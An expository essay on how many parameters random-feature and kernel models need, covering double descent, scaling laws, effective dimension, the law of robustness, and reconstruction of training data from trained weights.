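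Any prediction of a linear method is a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁y₁ + … + s_n y_n, with weights that depend on the input. They define the effective number of parameters as n times the average of s₁² + … + s_n². Averaged over the training inputs, this number equals N for least squares with N below n, and n for every interpolator. Averaged over fresh inputs, it falls again above the threshold. In their experiments, when test error was plotted against the fresh-input average, the second descent turned back toward smaller parameter counts.

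We can check the argument against Mei and Montanari's formula. With fixed weights, noise of variance σ² in the labels gives a prediction a variance of σ²(s₁² + … + s_n²), so the effective count on fresh inputs is simply nV. In the example with n = 300, it gives:

| Neurons N | Effective parameters on fresh inputs | Error without noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 33 | 0.88 |
| 150 | 300 | 0.62 |
| 270 | 2,700 | 1.6 |
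| 330 | 3,100 | 1.5 |
| 743 | 300 | 0.13 |
| 3,000 | 130 | 0.044 |
| very wide | 97 | 0.028 |

The second descent does disappear, because adding neurons above the threshold lowers the effective parameter count, and the error falls with it. However, the points do not lie on a single U-shaped curve. Models with 150 and 743 neurons both have 300 effective parameters, but the wider one has about a fifth of the error because its features can express more of the target. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, found a similar pattern when they plotted the error of random-feature models against the length of the weight vector. At the same length, wide models consistently have lower error than narrow ones.

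The effective count is also a strange count, since it is 2,700 for a model with 270 trained weights. It measures sensitivity to label noise, so it agrees with the variance by definition. It is useful for diagnosing that sensitivity because, for random features, we can compute it from the inputs alone. It cannot replace the approximation error, which depends on the target.

Curth and colleagues also suggest that earlier statisticians seldom saw a second descent partly because they often measured error on the original training inputs with freshly drawn labels. Every interpolator predicts the original label at each of those inputs, so all interpolators have the same error by this measure, and extra width cannot reduce it.

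### What N = n marks

The fitting rule is right that exact fitting begins at N = n. For a fit without a penalty, the factors N/(n − N) below n and n/(N − n) above n exceed 1 between N = n/2 and N = 2n. In this range, the peak adds more error than the noise and the unexpressed part of the target combined. Tuning a penalty is the obvious remedy here, and widening the model well past 2n is another. The overfitting warning wrongly implies that all models beyond this peak fail.

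The peak may be easy to miss in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent may be the reason. This is plausible because early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty in random-feature models. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says there is still no complete theory of the peak for deep networks.

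## What replaces the raw count when data and targets have structure?

On the sphere, a random-feature model trained on n examples needs somewhat more than n neurons to predict as well as its infinitely wide limit. Far fewer appear to be enough under an older theorem. In *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, Rudi and Rosasco (2016) proved that about √n log n features give the same guaranteed accuracy as kernel ridge regression. With a million examples, that is about 14,000 features instead of more than a million.

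The two theorems do not contradict each other. They compare the random-feature model with different versions of the kernel method, on different targets.

### √n features, or more than n?

Rudi and Rosasco measure the target by its kernel norm. Its square is the sum of β_j²/ξ_j over the kernel's components, where β_j is the target's coefficient on the j-th component and ξ_j is that component's weight. The norm is large if much of the target lies on components with little weight.

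The theorem assumes that the labels and features are bounded and that the best predictor has a finite kernel norm. In the notation used so far, the penalty is λ = √n. With about √n log n features, the test error is at most a constant times 1/√n. An earlier analysis by Rahimi and Recht required on the order of n features for a guarantee of this kind. Using √n features reduces the computing time from order n³ to order n² and the memory from n² to n^1.5, ignoring logarithms.

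The large penalty explains why so few features are enough. Ridge regression on the kernel keeps a fraction of about ξ_j/(ξ_j + λ/n) of component j, where ξ_j is the component's weight. With λ = √n, it mostly discards components whose weight is below 1/√n. The weights sum to the mean square of a feature, which is 0.5 for the plain ReLU, so at most 0.5√n of them can be above 1/√n. A model with a few times √n features has room for all of these.

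Rudi and Rosasco call the sum of the kept fractions,

Σ_j ξ_j/(ξ_j + λ/n),

the effective dimension. It counts each component by how much of it survives the penalty.

We can compare the two theorems using the plain ReLU with d = 100 and n = 100,000. The penalty √n is 316, and the effective dimension is about 74. On a purely quadratic target, the kernel method with this penalty keeps about 0.5 per cent of each component, so its error is about 0.99. A random-feature model with √n log n ≈ 3,600 features can easily match that error. But with a penalty near zero, the kernel method learns the quadratic target almost perfectly, with an error below 0.001 if the labels have no noise. The 3,600-feature model cannot get its error below about 0.46 with any choice of output weights, because the quadratic part has 5,049 components.

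Mei and colleagues compare the random-feature model with the second of these kernel methods, without assuming that the target has a finite kernel norm. They measure error relative to the target's mean square and require the random-feature model to match the kernel method's error up to a vanishing term. A bound of order 1/√n is looser, because a model with three times the kernel method's error can also satisfy it.

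Rudi and Rosasco's bound is also too loose to be informative for this target at this sample size. A quadratic target with mean square 1 has a squared kernel norm of 5,049/0.08, or about 63,000, and the constant in the bound has to grow in proportion to this norm. At n = 100,000 the bound is therefore on the order of 200, while predicting a constant gives an error of 1. For a target with a squared kernel norm of 1, the bound is about 0.003. The quadratic part of such a target has a mean square of at most 0.000016, so missing all of it adds very little to the error.

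With the dimension fixed, adding data eventually makes the bound informative for the quadratic target as well. Ignoring constants, the bound falls below 0.1 when n is around 4 × 10¹¹. By then √n is about 630,000, far more than the 5,049 quadratic components. In general, a degree-k target has a squared kernel norm of order d^k, so the bound is informative only when √n is well above d^k, which is also the number of neurons the staircase requires.

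So the representation rule holds in both settings. What differs is how many components the kernel method is trying to learn.

### Weights that fall as a power law

On the sphere, the components come in large groups of equal weight, which produces the steps in the staircase. In many other problems the weights fall smoothly. A standard model of this has two exponents:

- The weight of component j is ξ_j = j^(−α), with α above 1. A larger α means that the kernel concentrates on fewer components.
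- The squared coefficient of the target on component j is β_j² = j^(−(1 + 2αr)), with r above 0. A larger r means a smoother target. The kernel norm is finite when r is above 1/2.

After the first m components, the target has a mean square of order m^(−2αr) left.

Defilippis and colleagues used their formula for the test error to work out how it scales with n and N in this model. Let m be the smallest of three numbers:

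m = min{(n/λ)^(1/α), N, n}.

The first is the number of components whose weight is above λ/n. Up to constants and logarithms, m is the number of components that the model learns, and for r up to 1 the test error is

m^(−2αr) + m^(1 − 2α min(r, 1/2))/N + τ² m/n.

The first term is the part of the target beyond component m. The second comes from using N random mixtures of components instead of the components themselves, and it matters only when r is above 1/2. The last is the cost of estimating m coefficients from noisy labels. (For r above 1 the first exponent stops improving, because ridge regression cannot take advantage of the extra smoothness.)

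With no noise or penalty, m is the smaller of n and N, as on the sphere. For α = 2 and r = 1/2, doubling the smaller number cuts the error to roughly a quarter. On logarithmic axes, the error now follows a nearly straight line, with no flat stretches where more neurons or more data don't help.

Noise does more harm here than on the sphere. When N is at least n and the penalty is negligible, m = n, and the last term is a constant multiple of τ² that does not shrink as we add data. For an infinitely wide model, the kernel formula from earlier sections gives this constant as α − 1. With α = 2, the last term therefore equals the full noise variance when the model fits every noisy label exactly. On the sphere there are about d^k components with weights of order d^(−k), so the weights fall roughly as 1/j. This corresponds to α close to 1 and a constant close to zero, consistent with the harmless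 overfitting we found there.

The explicit penalty is essential here. The best choice balances the first and last terms, which gives m = n^(1/(2αr + 1)) and an error of order n^(−2αr/(2αr + 1)), again for r up to 1. No method can achieve a better exponent over all targets of this smoothness.

### How many features match the kernel?

Let α = 2, r = 1/2 and n = 1,000,000. The best m is then n^(1/3) = 100, the best penalty is of order 100, and the error is of order 0.0001. For r up to 1/2, Defilippis and colleagues find that the smallest number of features that matches the kernel's exponent is also of order m, which is 100 here. Rudi and Rosasco's theorem for power laws requires n^(2/3) = 10,000 features, times a logarithm.

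These statements are about powers of n, and constants matter in practice. The table gives the full formula's values for the same problem with λ = 100 and noise of the same variance as the target.

| Features N | Test error | Ratio to the kernel method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.00016 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 1.03 |
| infinite | 0.00012 | 1 |

With 100 features, the error is nine times that of the kernel method. Changing the penalty hardly helps, because the approximation error alone is about 0.00096. One hundred random mixtures of all the components are a much worse basis than the first 100 components, which would leave only 0.00004 of the target unexplained. A thousand features come close to the kernel method, and ten thousand, still only 1 per cent of n, match it for practical purposes.

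Smoother targets can require more features. With r = 1 and the same α and n, the model has to learn only about 16 components, but matching the kernel's exponent takes on the order of n^(3/5), or 4,000, features. This is because the kernel method now reaches an error of order 0.00002, and the second term in the random-feature model's error, which falls only as 1/N, has to be just as small. The representation rule therefore greatly underestimates the number of features needed for smooth targets, although it gives the right order for rough ones.

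Rudi and Rosasco noted that they had no lower bounds on the number of features, so their count might have been too high, and for r between 1/2 and 1 it was. Their general theorem has to allow for the worst single feature the random draw could produce, whereas Defilippis and colleagues assume that features behave alike, in the sense that quadratic functions of a feature's coefficients stay close to their averages. Another theorem by Rudi and Rosasco, for features well matched to the data, has the same exponent as the result of Defilippis and colleagues.

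They also tested that theorem in simulations with a spline kernel on the interval from 0 to 1. For n between 1,000 and 10,000, they recorded how many features were needed to bring the error within 5 per cent of the kernel method's, over 100 repetitions. The theorem predicted that this number would grow as n^(1/3) in one setting and n^(1/2) in the other, and the measurements agreed to within one standard deviation.

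The assumption about features does not strictly hold for neurons on the sphere, though Defilippis and colleagues expect their result to extend to this case. A separate calculation supports the exponents they found. In 2024 Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived scaling laws for a simpler model, ridge regression on random linear projections of Gaussian data, also with power laws for the weights and the target. The two sets of exponents match one for one. Both groups were partly interested in the scaling laws of large neural networks, whose error also falls as a power of the numbers of samples and parameters. A random-feature model can show how such power laws arise, but its exponents depend on a fixed kernel, and a network that learns its features need not have the same exponents.

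### A student trained on another model's labels

The scaling laws lead to an example of a smaller model outperforming a larger one. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two random-feature models trained in sequence. The teacher learns from n noisy labels, and the student trains only on fresh inputs labeled with the teacher's predictions. Research on language models motivated the study by showing that a strong model trained on a weak model's labels can outperform the weak one.

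Let m_t and m_s be the numbers of components the teacher and student keep, calculated as above. Wu and colleagues show that the student's error can fall with a better exponent than the teacher's only if m_s grows more slowly than m_t.

Suppose again that α = 2, r = 1/2 and n = 1,000,000, and that the noise has the same variance as the target. A very wide teacher with no penalty fits all the noisy labels. Its error is about 1, the same as a constant predictor's, and more data would not reduce it. Now suppose a student is trained on a million fresh inputs labeled by this teacher, with a penalty that keeps about 100 components. The teacher's error is spread over roughly a million components, so only about one part in ten thousand of it carries over to the student. The student's error is of order 0.0001, the best possible order for this problem, and reaching it takes only on the order of 100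 features.

The teacher here has more than a million trained weights, and its only problem is the missing penalty. With the best penalty, it would have reached the same exponent by itself, and no student could have improved on it. A suitable student always achieves a better exponent than the teacher when noise dominates the teacher's error, but can do so only in some settings when the unlearned part of the target dominates.

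Wu and colleagues derived these laws from a formula for the student's error. Their proof that the formula is accurate covers only part of the range, because it bounds the formula's absolute error, which can exceed the test error when the test error is very small. In simulations with synthetic data and MNIST digits, the measured errors followed the formula closely.

### Inputs with a few strong directions

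So far, we have described structure through the kernel's weights, but in applications it usually comes from the inputs. Images, for example, vary much more in their broad patterns of light and dark than in their fine detail, and the broad patterns are also more informative about what the image shows.

In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) model this structure with d-dimensional inputs that have variance s² along each of d₀ strong directions and variance 1 along each of the others. The target depends only on the strong directions. Neither the kernel method nor the random first layer receives any information about which directions are strong.

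We can estimate how the kernel treats a strong direction from its share of the total variance, which is about s²/(s²d₀ + d). A component of degree k in the strong directions has a weight of about the k-th power of this share. On the original sphere the share is 1/d, which gives the familiar weights of order d^(−k). Here the reciprocal of the share is d₀ + d/s², and its larger term is the effective dimension:

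d_eff = max{d₀, d/s²}.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that d_eff replaces d in both staircases, the one in n for kernel ridge regression and the one in N for random features with unlimited data. Both results again hold in the limit of large d, and they require d₀ and s² to be powers of d. If s² stays at a fixed value such as 2 while d grows, the exponents do not change.

The table uses d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the dimensions in their simulations.

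| Variance ratio s² | Strong directions' share of variance | d_eff | d_eff² | d_eff³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1.07 billion |
| 8 | 11% | 128 | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 50% | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

With a variance ratio of 8, the strong directions hold only 11 per cent of the total variance, yet the requirement for learning a quadratic target falls by a factor of 64. At a ratio of 64, the model does as well as it would if the data contained only the 16 relevant directions. Larger ratios bring no further improvement, because a quadratic target in 16 directions still has on the order of 16² components to learn.

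In the simulations, the target had quadratic, cubic and quartic parts of equal size and no linear part. To measure the approximation error, Ghorbani and colleagues trained random-feature models with 100 to 711,680 neurons on 2²⁰ (about a million) examples, for variance ratios from 1 to about 500. The error curves for different ratios were very different when plotted against the number of neurons N, but nearly coincided when plotted against log N / log d_eff. They also fitted an infinitely wide neural tangent model with 50 to 100,000 examples. Its error fell to that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ when the number of examples n was roughly d_eff^ℓ.

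This is good evidence that d_eff is the right measure for inputs of this kind, but the target was chosen to suit it. If the target depended on the weak directions, the strong ones would only make it harder to learn. A weak direction has a share of 1/(s²d₀ + d), which is at most 1/d, so learning a degree-k target would take at least on the order of d^k examples.

### Adding noise to images

Ghorbani and colleagues then tested whether the same mechanism operates on images. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing, each with 784 pixels, in 10 classes. They split every image into low spatial frequencies, which describe broad patterns, and high spatial frequencies, which describe fine detail. They added random noise to only the high frequencies, in both the training and test images. The low frequencies hold over 95 per cent of the variation in the original images.

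At the highest setting, the noise was three times as large as the image, so it had nine times the energy. Rescaling each noisy image to a fixed total size then left every low-frequency direction with about a tenth of its former share of the variance. By the argument above, the weights of quadratic components in those directions fall about a hundredfold.

They compared a random-feature model with 321,126 neurons, a neural tangent model and an ordinary two-layer network with 4,096 neurons each, and the corresponding kernel methods. With one output per class, the random-feature model has 3.2 million trained weights, about as many as the neural tangent model and the ordinary network. All of these methods had similar accuracy on the original images. As the noise increased, the accuracy of the random-feature, neural tangent and kernel methods dropped quickly, while the ordinary network's accuracy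 dropped much less.

This experiment used the same n, N, d and labels at every noise level, so a comparison of parameter and sample counts would have predicted the same accuracy throughout.

Noise can also hide information that any method would need, so the comparison with the ordinary network matters. A second test used 10,000 greyscale images of aeroplanes and cats from the CIFAR-10 collection, with 1,024 pixels each. Without noise, the ordinary network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the neural tangent kernel method, and with the strongest noise it was 4.5 points more accurate.

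A third experiment did the reverse and kept the strong directions but made them useless. In the full-colour CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the lowest frequencies with random values that had the same means and covariances as the originals. The inputs had the same distribution of variance as before, but any information about the label now had to come from the weaker directions. They compared a small convolutional network with its tangent kernel:

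| Frequencies replaced | Convolutional network | Its tangent kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 87.7% | 77.6% |
| lowest 1.5% | 84.7% | 58.2% |

The kernel method lost 19 points when 1.5 per cent of the frequencies became uninformative, and the network lost 3. The theorem does not cover this kernel, which is not rotation-invariant, so the experiment shows only that the same idea applies more widely. None of the image experiments measured an effective dimension or tested for a staircase. I find them convincing evidence for the direction of the effect, but they don't establish how many neurons or examples a given set of images requires.

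### 4,225 features, of which 1,089 are active

In the examples so far, the effective number of components depended on the kernel's weights and the penalty. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) changed this number directly in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*. They trained a model to compute a − b modulo 97, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 96, using 3,763 of the 97² = 9,409 possible pairs for training.

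The features were waves rather than random functions. They were the sines and cosines of 2π(ua + vb)/97 for all whole numbers u and v from −M to M. These waves span (2M + 1)² dimensions, which Kam and colleagues count as modes. Training adjusted only the output weights, as in a random-feature model. The model had to predict a point on a circle whose angle represents the answer. This target is a single wave with u = 1 and v = −1, so every model with M ≥ 1 can represent it exactly.

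With M = 32 there are 4,225 modes, more than the number of examples, and the model gave the right answer for only 18.5 per cent of the unseen pairs. Kam and colleagues then set all the modes with u or v beyond ±16 to zero. The feature table kept the same number of columns, but only 1,089 modes were active. The accuracy rose to 100 per cent with all three random seeds.

A weight on a column of zeros cannot affect any prediction, so the masked model effectively has 1,089 modes, and the other 3,136 are idle. This makes the result less surprising, but it still shows clearly that the raw count doesn't determine the outcome, since the two models have the same nominal number of parameters and opposite results.

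Kam and colleagues also varied the number of modes without masking, with the same penalty and number of examples:

| Active modes | Modes per example | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,369 | 0.36 | 99.9% |
| 1,849 | 0.49 | 99.2% |
| 2,401 | 0.64 | 91.2% |
| 3,249 | 0.86 | 50.6% |
| 4,225 | 1.12 | 18.5% |
| 6,561 | 1.74 | 6.6% |

The penalty makes accuracy poor already at 3,249 modes, even though the model cannot yet fit arbitrary labels, there is no noise, and 3,763 examples are enough to determine all the coefficients. As the number of modes approaches the number of examples, the feature table again gets very small singular values, and the penalty removes the part of the target that lies along the corresponding directions. With 2,401 modes and a penalty close to zero, Kam and colleagues found perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. Beyond 3,763 modes, the examples no longer determine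 all the coefficients, and some of the target is lost whatever the penalty.

The accuracy measure makes the fall look steeper. An answer counts as correct only if the predicted angle is within 1.9 degrees of the true one, so even a modest squared error can make accuracy very low.

Kam and colleagues point out that even the number of active modes only approximates what matters. The exact error depends on how the target is distributed over the large and small singular values. They tested one target, one penalty and one training-set size, so the collapse between about 2,400 and 3,250 modes is not a general threshold.

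Kam and colleagues were mainly interested in grokking, in which a model fits its training data long before it begins to predict well. Xu, Vardi and Safran proved such a delay for overparametrised ridge regression, and experiments with random Gaussian features also show it. With the wave features and this penalty, Kam and colleagues found that the model either learned the rule without a delay or never learned it.

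The collapse is consistent with the earlier result that extra neurons are harmless once N is well above n. Extra random neurons only bring the kernel closer to a fixed limit, whereas each new wave adds a component the model did not have before, with the same weight as the one wave that matters. Because all 6,561 modes have equal weight, the model does not favor the right one, and 3,763 examples are too few to single it out. If the weights had fallen quickly with frequency, as in the power-law model, the extra high-frequency waves would have done much less damage.

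## What do parameters beyond the number of samples still change?

Once a random-feature model has far more neurons than examples, widening it barely changes its test error, but can still change how steeply the fitted function varies between inputs and how much can be learned about the training data from the trained weights. For both properties, the relevant number of parameters is near nd, the number of examples times the input dimension. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, exact fitting becomes possible at 10,000 parameters, while nd is one million.

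### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If L is small, a small change to an input can't alter the prediction much, even if an adversary picks the change.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many parameters. Suppose the inputs have length about 1 and the label noise has variance τ². If a model with p parameters has a training error of τ² − ε or less, then with high probability L is at least of order

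(ε/τ) √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. For labels of pure noise with variance 1 and an exact fit, the bound in our example is about 10 at p = 10,000, about 3 at p = 100,000 and about 1 at p = 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Under this condition, any function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian inputs and inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere or hypercube satisfy it, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

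The proof starts with a single function f and labels set by coin flips to +1 or −1. On the unit sphere at d = 100, a function with L = 1 mostly stays within about 0.1 of its average. The average cannot be close to both +1 and −1, so f takes at least one of these values on only a tiny share of inputs, of order e^(−d/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. About half the examples have that label, so the chance that f fits all of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²).

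A class with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits the data is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². The factor d appears because each example reduces the chance that a given smooth function fits the data by a factor of e^(d/L²), while each parameter multiplies the number of candidate functions by only about e.

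Bubeck and Sellke also describe a function that attains the bound. It has a smooth bump of radius 1 around each training input, whose height is the label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.4 apart, so each bump is zero at the other training inputs. Specifying this function takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 1,010,000 in our example. It is useless for prediction because a fresh input is also about 1.4 from every training input, so the function's value there is zero.

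Smoothness can prevent a low test error on the unit sphere. A function with Lipschitz constant L has a variance of at most L²/(d − 1) there, so at d = 100 and L = 1 its standard deviation is at most about 0.1. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, the test error is then at least 0.81. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes an L of at least 6.8, for which the law requires only about 22,000 parameters if the noise is as large as the target. The count nd therefore matters most when the target varies slowly, for instance when the inputs form well-separated clusters with one label each.

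The law also applies only to models that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that it doesn't apply if training stops when the training error reaches the noise level. A large enough ridge penalty also prevents the model from fitting the noise.

### How firm is the factor d?

The factor d comes from isoperimetry, and it weakens for inputs with heavier tails. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies inputs with exponential tails, such as independent coordinates from a Laplace distribution. The original bound still holds as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. For much larger p, the proven bound falls to order n√d/p, so a smooth fit might need only n√d parameters, or 100,000 in our example. Peter constructs inputs for which this weaker bound has the right order, but only at enormous ratios of p to n. For arbitrary bounded inputs, *A Law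 of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a bound without the factor d, which Peter states as order √(n/p).

It is unclear which dimension to use for real data. Bubeck and Sellke compare their prediction with results on MNIST, but call the comparison highly speculative. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is roughly one to ten million. In earlier experiments by another group, networks trained to resist adversarial changes went from about 10 to 90 per cent accuracy on altered digits at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95 per cent at around three million. The jump to 90 per cent falls between n and the predicted range for nd, so the comparison is little help in choosing between the two counts.

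A classifier's output jumps at the boundary between classes, so its Lipschitz constant is not a useful measure of its robustness. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues replace it with the average distance from an input to that boundary. They prove that fitting noisy labels while keeping this distance large also takes about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance increased with network width.

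### Random features do not reach the bound

The law gives a number of parameters that is necessary but may not be sufficient for a particular model. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) proved in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* that it is not sufficient for random features.

One measure of robustness is sensitivity, the length of a fresh input times the length of the model's gradient at that input. If an adversary changes the input by 1 per cent of its length, the output changes by up to about 1 per cent of the sensitivity. A robust model's sensitivity should stay bounded as n and d grow.

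The theorem applies to the minimum-norm interpolator when the labels are noisy, N is well above both n and d, n is well below d^1.5, and the activation function is smooth and has a linear part. Under these conditions, the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however large N is. But the universal bound √(nd/N) shrinks towards zero as N grows.

The cause follows from the earlier description of a wide model as a polynomial fit plus narrow spikes. When n is between d and d^1.5, the model estimates d linear coefficients, and the noise gives each an error of about τ/√n. Together these errors produce a gradient of length τ√(d/n). Since the inputs here have length √d, the sensitivity is about τd/√n, which is larger than τn^(1/6) throughout this range. Adding neurons doesn't help, because an infinitely wide model makes the same errors.

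When d = 10,000, n = 100,000 and τ = 1, the errors in the linear coefficients add only 0.1 to the test error but give a sensitivity of about 32. An adversary who changes an input by 1 per cent of its length can shift the prediction by 0.3, while a random change of the same size typically shifts it by 0.003.

The target can also make a model sensitive. A linear target with mean square 1 has a sensitivity of √d, or 100 here, so any model that learns it accurately is at least about that sensitive. The theorem shows that noise would keep random features from being robust even if the target were flat. It requires n to be smaller than d^1.5, so it does not cover our example with n = 10,000 and d = 100, where d^1.5 is 1,000. Bombari and colleagues leave open whether this restriction on n is necessary.

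In simulations by Bombari and colleagues with d = 1,000 and 400 to 1,600 examples, the sensitivity of tanh features levelled off as N grew. With the activation t², which has no linear part, sensitivity was much lower and kept falling. The two activations also differed greatly in sensitivity on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. But t² features can represent only quadratic functions. Bombari and colleagues also prove that a neural tangent model with an even activation can reach the universal bound, up to a logarithm.

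### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

Choosing the first layer to suit the data removes the obstacle. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) constructs a ReLU network with 2n neurons, using two for each training input to form a bump at that input. If the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, the network fits any labels between −1 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant below 5. Its first layer has about 2n × d weights, so the parameter count is again on the order of nd when those weights are included.

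The main result of the same paper, from July 2026, is that much narrower two-layer networks cannot do this even with enormous weights. Bubeck and Sellke had to limit the size of the weights so that a finite set of functions could approximate the whole class. Some limit is essential for three layers, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. For two layers, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that any network with N neurons that fits noisy labels has L at least of order √(n/N), whatever its weights. Such a network has about Nd weights, so this bound is the same as √(nd/p).

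Shmalo proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. On a ball, the slope therefore changes by at most 2L at each bend, even when the original weights are huge. A similar limit holds on the sphere, so the proof can use limits on the function instead of limits on the weights. With smooth activations, two neurons with huge opposite weights can almost cancel, and the conjecture is still largely open.

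For random features themselves, the older law gives a stronger bound than Shmalo's. Only the N trained weights count as parameters in the older law, so its bound is √(nd/N), which is √d times larger.

In a small experiment with d = 24 and 192 random labels, Shmalo trained networks to fit the labels while keeping their slopes small. As the width grew from 24 to 384, the largest measured slope fell only from 5.5 to 4.8, while √(n/N) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The results were consistent with the law, but training did not find the smoothest functions the law allows.

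### Recovering the training inputs from the weights

Extra parameters also affect privacy. Suppose an attacker knows the frozen first layer, the activation function and the trained output weights of a minimum-norm interpolator. The vector of N output weights is a combination of the n training feature vectors, which gives N equations for nd unknown input coordinates and n unknown coefficients.

*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar count for networks with both layers trained, and warns that having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. In its setting, one can recover only certain sums over the training inputs when the activation is linear or quadratic, but powers of three and above can make it possible to determine the individual inputs that influenced the final weights.

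For random features, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, prove that N well above nd is enough to guarantee that if the feature vectors of n candidate inputs span all the training feature vectors, then every candidate is close to some training input. The theorem requires inputs of length √d without heavy tails, n at most of order d, and N well above nd log² d. The activation must have a linear part, no constant or quadratic part, and both an odd and an even part of degree three or higher.

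Under these conditions, the candidates and the training inputs span the same n-dimensional space of features, so each candidate's feature vector is a combination of training feature vectors. The proof compares the degree-three-and-higher parts of these vectors, where two inputs overlap noticeably only if they are almost parallel, as with the weight vectors earlier. Each coefficient in the combination must be close to the candidate's overlap with that training input, and the squared coefficients must sum to about 1. The squares of many small overlaps cannot add up to 1, so the candidate must nearly coincide with one training input.

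These estimates must hold for every candidate on the sphere at once. Their error is of order √(nd/N), up to logarithms, so N must be well above nd.

The theorem leaves two gaps. Several candidates could be copies of the same training input, which Iurada and colleagues rule out only for n = 2. An attacker also has only one weight vector, not the whole space that the training features span. Iurada and colleagues adjust the candidates by gradient descent until the span of their features contains the trained weight vector, but they do not prove that this recovers the data.

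Reconstruction worked well in experiments with ReLU random features trained on n = 100 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and trucks, with d = 3,072. The training error reached zero at N = 100, but the reconstruction error dropped only when N was around nd, or 307,200. At ten times that width, the recovered images looked the same as the originals. Some runs produced photographic negatives, because the ReLU has no odd parts of degree three or higher to fix the sign. Adding tanh to the activation removed this ambiguity.

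The method also recovered images from two-layer networks and deep residual networks trained in every layer. Iurada and colleagues counted only the last layer's weights in these networks, and the reconstruction error again began to fall once that number passed nd. The attacker in these tests also knew the last layer's starting weights.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf et al., 2026) closes part of the gap for random features with bounded activations. It shows that if the attacker solves the optimisation problem exactly and the model is wide enough, every training input has a candidate near it. However, the condition on the width implies that N is at least of order n⁴d. For 100 images this is a million times nd, so the result does not explain the threshold in the experiments. The paper also shows that if the inputs lie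 in an r-dimensional subspace, r replaces d in the condition.

Iurada and colleagues suspect that the whole training set cannot be recovered when N is below nd, because N weights of fixed precision cannot then store nd arbitrary numbers. This limit would not protect every example, since a model might still memorise outliers, and earlier work shows that an attacker who knows all the other examples can sometimes recover the missing one.

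### Different aims, different counts

The number of parameters needed depends on the aim:

| Aim | Parameters needed | For n = 10,000 and d = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit any labels exactly | n | 10,000 |
| Come close to the test error of a very wide random-feature model | roughly 10n to 20n | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Fit noisy labels smoothly with the best possible model | about nd | 1,000,000 |
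| Make the whole training set recoverable from random features | well above nd | several million |

The figure in the second row comes from the earlier calculations at d = 50. The last row extrapolates beyond the reconstruction theorem, which requires n to be at most of order d. Random features have no entry for smooth fitting because no width is enough under the conditions of Bombari and colleagues.

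A random-feature model with 100,000 neurons would give most of the available accuracy while keeping the width at a tenth of nd. Widening it to ten million neurons would improve the predictions only slightly and could expose the training data.

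## Does the count still hold when the first layer is trained slightly?

In a random-feature model, the number of trained weights p equals the number of neurons N, so we cannot tell from the results so far which of the two matters. The neural tangent model separates them by letting the first-layer weights move slightly from their random starting values, so each neuron has d trained weights and p = Nd.

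### Moving the first-layer weights

Suppose training changes the first-layer weights of neuron i from w_i to w_i + u_i. If u_i is small, a first-order expansion gives

σ((w_i + u_i)·x) ≈ σ(w_i·x) + (u_i·x) σ′(w_i·x),

where σ′ is the derivative of the activation function. The second term is the change in the neuron's output. Multiplying it by the output weight a_i, writing b_i = a_i u_i and adding up the neurons gives the neural tangent model:

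g(x) = (b_1·x) σ′(w_1·x) + … + (b_N·x) σ′(w_N·x).

Each b_i is a list of d adjustable numbers, so p = Nd. The prediction is linear in these numbers, so we can fit them by ridge regression as before. For the plain ReLU, σ′(w_i·x) is 1 when w_i·x is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron i therefore adds an adjustable linear function on one half of the input space and nothing on the other half, whereas a random-feature neuron can only scale a fixed function.

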